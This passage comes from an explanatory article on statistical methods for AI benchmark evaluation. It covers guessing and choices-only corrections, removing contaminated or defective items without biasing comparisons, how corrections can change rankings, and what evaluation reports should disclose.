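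| Score | Calculation | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 780/1,000 | 78% | 1.3 points |
| After removing 240 items | 570/760 | 75% | 1.6 points |
| Corrected for uniform guessing | (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75 | 67% | 2.1 points |
| Corrected for the choices-only floor | (0.75 − 0.40)/0.60 | 58% | 2.6 points |

The last two rows are alternatives, because the 40% floor already includes what a random guesser would get. The 67% is the usual corrected score, and the 58% is a sensitivity check.

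The standard error of 2.6 points treats the 40% floor as exact. If the evaluator measured the floor on the same 760 items, it has its own standard error of about 1.8 points. Including it would raise the total to about 2.9 points if the two errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because both come from the same items. An evaluator can account for this by drawing many random samples of 760 items from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the accuracy, the floor and the corrected score for each sample.

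The evaluator also has to measure the floor again after removing items. Exposed items are often guessable too, since a model that remembers an item may recognise its correct option without seeing the question. Suppose the choices-only control got 120 of the 190 exposed items right, 13 of the 50 defective ones and 304 of the remaining items. Its score on the original test would be 43.7%. Using that floor with the cleaned accuracy of 75% would give a corrected score of 56% instead of 58%, because the evaluator would be deducting for clues in exposed items that had already been removed.

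Adding up the shares of items with each fault has the same problem. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues classified 45% of MMLU items as contaminated, 9% as having shortcuts and 64% as having at least two writing flaws. These shares add up to 118%, but 84% of the items had at least one of the faults. If the three faults occurred independently, about 82% would have at least one, so adding the shares counts many items more than once even if exposure and guessing are unrelated.

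### Choosing which items to drop

Removing flawed items changes the mix of subjects if some subjects have a larger share of them than others. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them, including 13.2% of those in mathematics and 41.5% of those in medicine. At those rates, a test with equal numbers of mathematics and medical items would be 60% mathematics after the flawed items were removed. A model better at mathematics than medicine would then score higher, even if none of the removed items had affected its score unfairly. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting each subject separately or weighting the subjects as they were before removal.

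The remaining items may also differ in difficulty. Evaluators sometimes compare a cleaned test with random subsets of the same size to see whether the rankings change more than sampling variation would explain. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) warns that this comparison can't show that the faults caused the change, because the cleaned subset may also differ in content. It recommends repairing the items and testing every model on both versions. The repaired items also need checking, because revision can leave old flaws and add new ones. When language models revised TruthfulQA items, the share with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, and more than half of the revised items gained new flaws.

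Choosing items after seeing one model's results biases the comparison in that model's favour. Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 items right, and 40 items have defective keys. Each model fails 30 of those 40, and both fail 20 of them. If the evaluator looks for defective keys only among A's errors, they remove the 30 defective items that A failed. A then has 800 right out of 970, or 82.5%, while B loses ten correct answers and has 790 right, or 81.4%. If the evaluator had removed all 40 defective items, both models would have scored 82.3%.

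Selecting items for how well they separate models causes a similar bias, because some items look informative only by luck. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one fit and re-estimated those slopes in a second. The items kept only 28% of their original slope on the safety benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised those figures to 68% and 76%. Evaluators can also select items using one group of models and then use those items to compare a different group.

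### When a correction changes the ranking

Correcting every system with the same floor on the same items never changes their order. With a 40% floor, for example, accuracies of 75% and 72% become 58% and 53%. The ranking can change if each system gets its own floor. If the first system scores 45% from the options alone and the second 35%, their corrected scores become 55% and 57%. That reversal may be unfair to the first system, since part of its advantage on the options alone could come from knowing enough to work out the missing questions. A common floor is safer for ranking, with each system's own choices-only score reported beside the ranking as a warning.

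The correction can also change how systems rank by their average over several tests, because it widens the gaps between scores more on tests with a high chance level. In the table, each system takes a two-option test and a free-form test with almost no chance of guessing correctly.

| System | Two-option test | Free-form test | Raw average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
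| Second | 80% | 72% | 76% | 66% |

The second system has the higher raw average, but the first ranks higher after correction because its 10-point lead on the two-option test becomes 20 points. Neither ranking is wrong, so the evaluator has to decide before seeing the results how much each test should count.

Correcting equally for exposure is harder because two models may have seen different items. Removing only the items each model has seen would leave them with different tests. If one model has seen 190 items and another has seen 60 others, the evaluator can remove all 250 for both. This leaves fewer items, but both models are compared on the same ones.

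*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) advises caution when the gap between two scores is smaller than the share of faulty items in the benchmark. This is sensible when the faults may affect models differently, but too strict as a general rule, because a defective answer key often lowers every model's score by about the same amount, as it did in the medical audit. If the evaluator can identify the faulty items, it is better to remove them and compare the models again.

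### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the result under different assumptions. A report should therefore give:

- the raw score, with the number of correct answers and the number of items
- every baseline the evaluator ran, with its score and how the evaluator obtained it
- the number of items removed for each reason, and whether the people who chose them had seen any model's results
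- the number of attempts per item and the rule for combining them
- the standard error or confidence interval of each score, and which sources of uncertainty it includes

The list also applies to the removals. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found no gain from the image on 20.2% of the questions in MMStar, an image benchmark, but only 3.2 percentage points of that was more than chance would produce. These findings came from three models. The paper recommends reporting such a fault rate with the rate expected by chance, its interval and how much it varies with the choice of models.

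Official guidance on these points is still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. NIST described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked for measures of agent reliability. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes evaluation design and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't specify which floor to use or which items to remove.

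A second NIST report, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty in more depth. It estimates generalized accuracy, which is how well a model would do on a wider pool of questions similar to those in the test. The standard errors in the worked example apply to that kind of claim. If the claim covered only those 760 questions, the only uncertainty would be whether the model would give the same answers again. NIST tested its approach on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, using statistical models that, like item response theory, allow for differences in question difficulty. NIST found that these statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

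Academic recommendations cover more of the list. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark builders prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the claim that a test measures the intended ability. But researchers have paid less attention to reporting than to data and measures. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024 and found that only 24 dealt with reporting. It notes that publishing only a score can hide how the evaluator marked the answers and which examples the system failed, and that publishing results for individual items would help.

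Publishing the items as well would make them easier for future models to memorise. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend protecting live test items but publishing the procedures. An evaluator can follow that advice and still release a table with one row per item, showing the subject, the reason for any exclusion and whether each system and baseline passed. Others can then recalculate the scores with a different floor or different exclusions, without seeing the questions.
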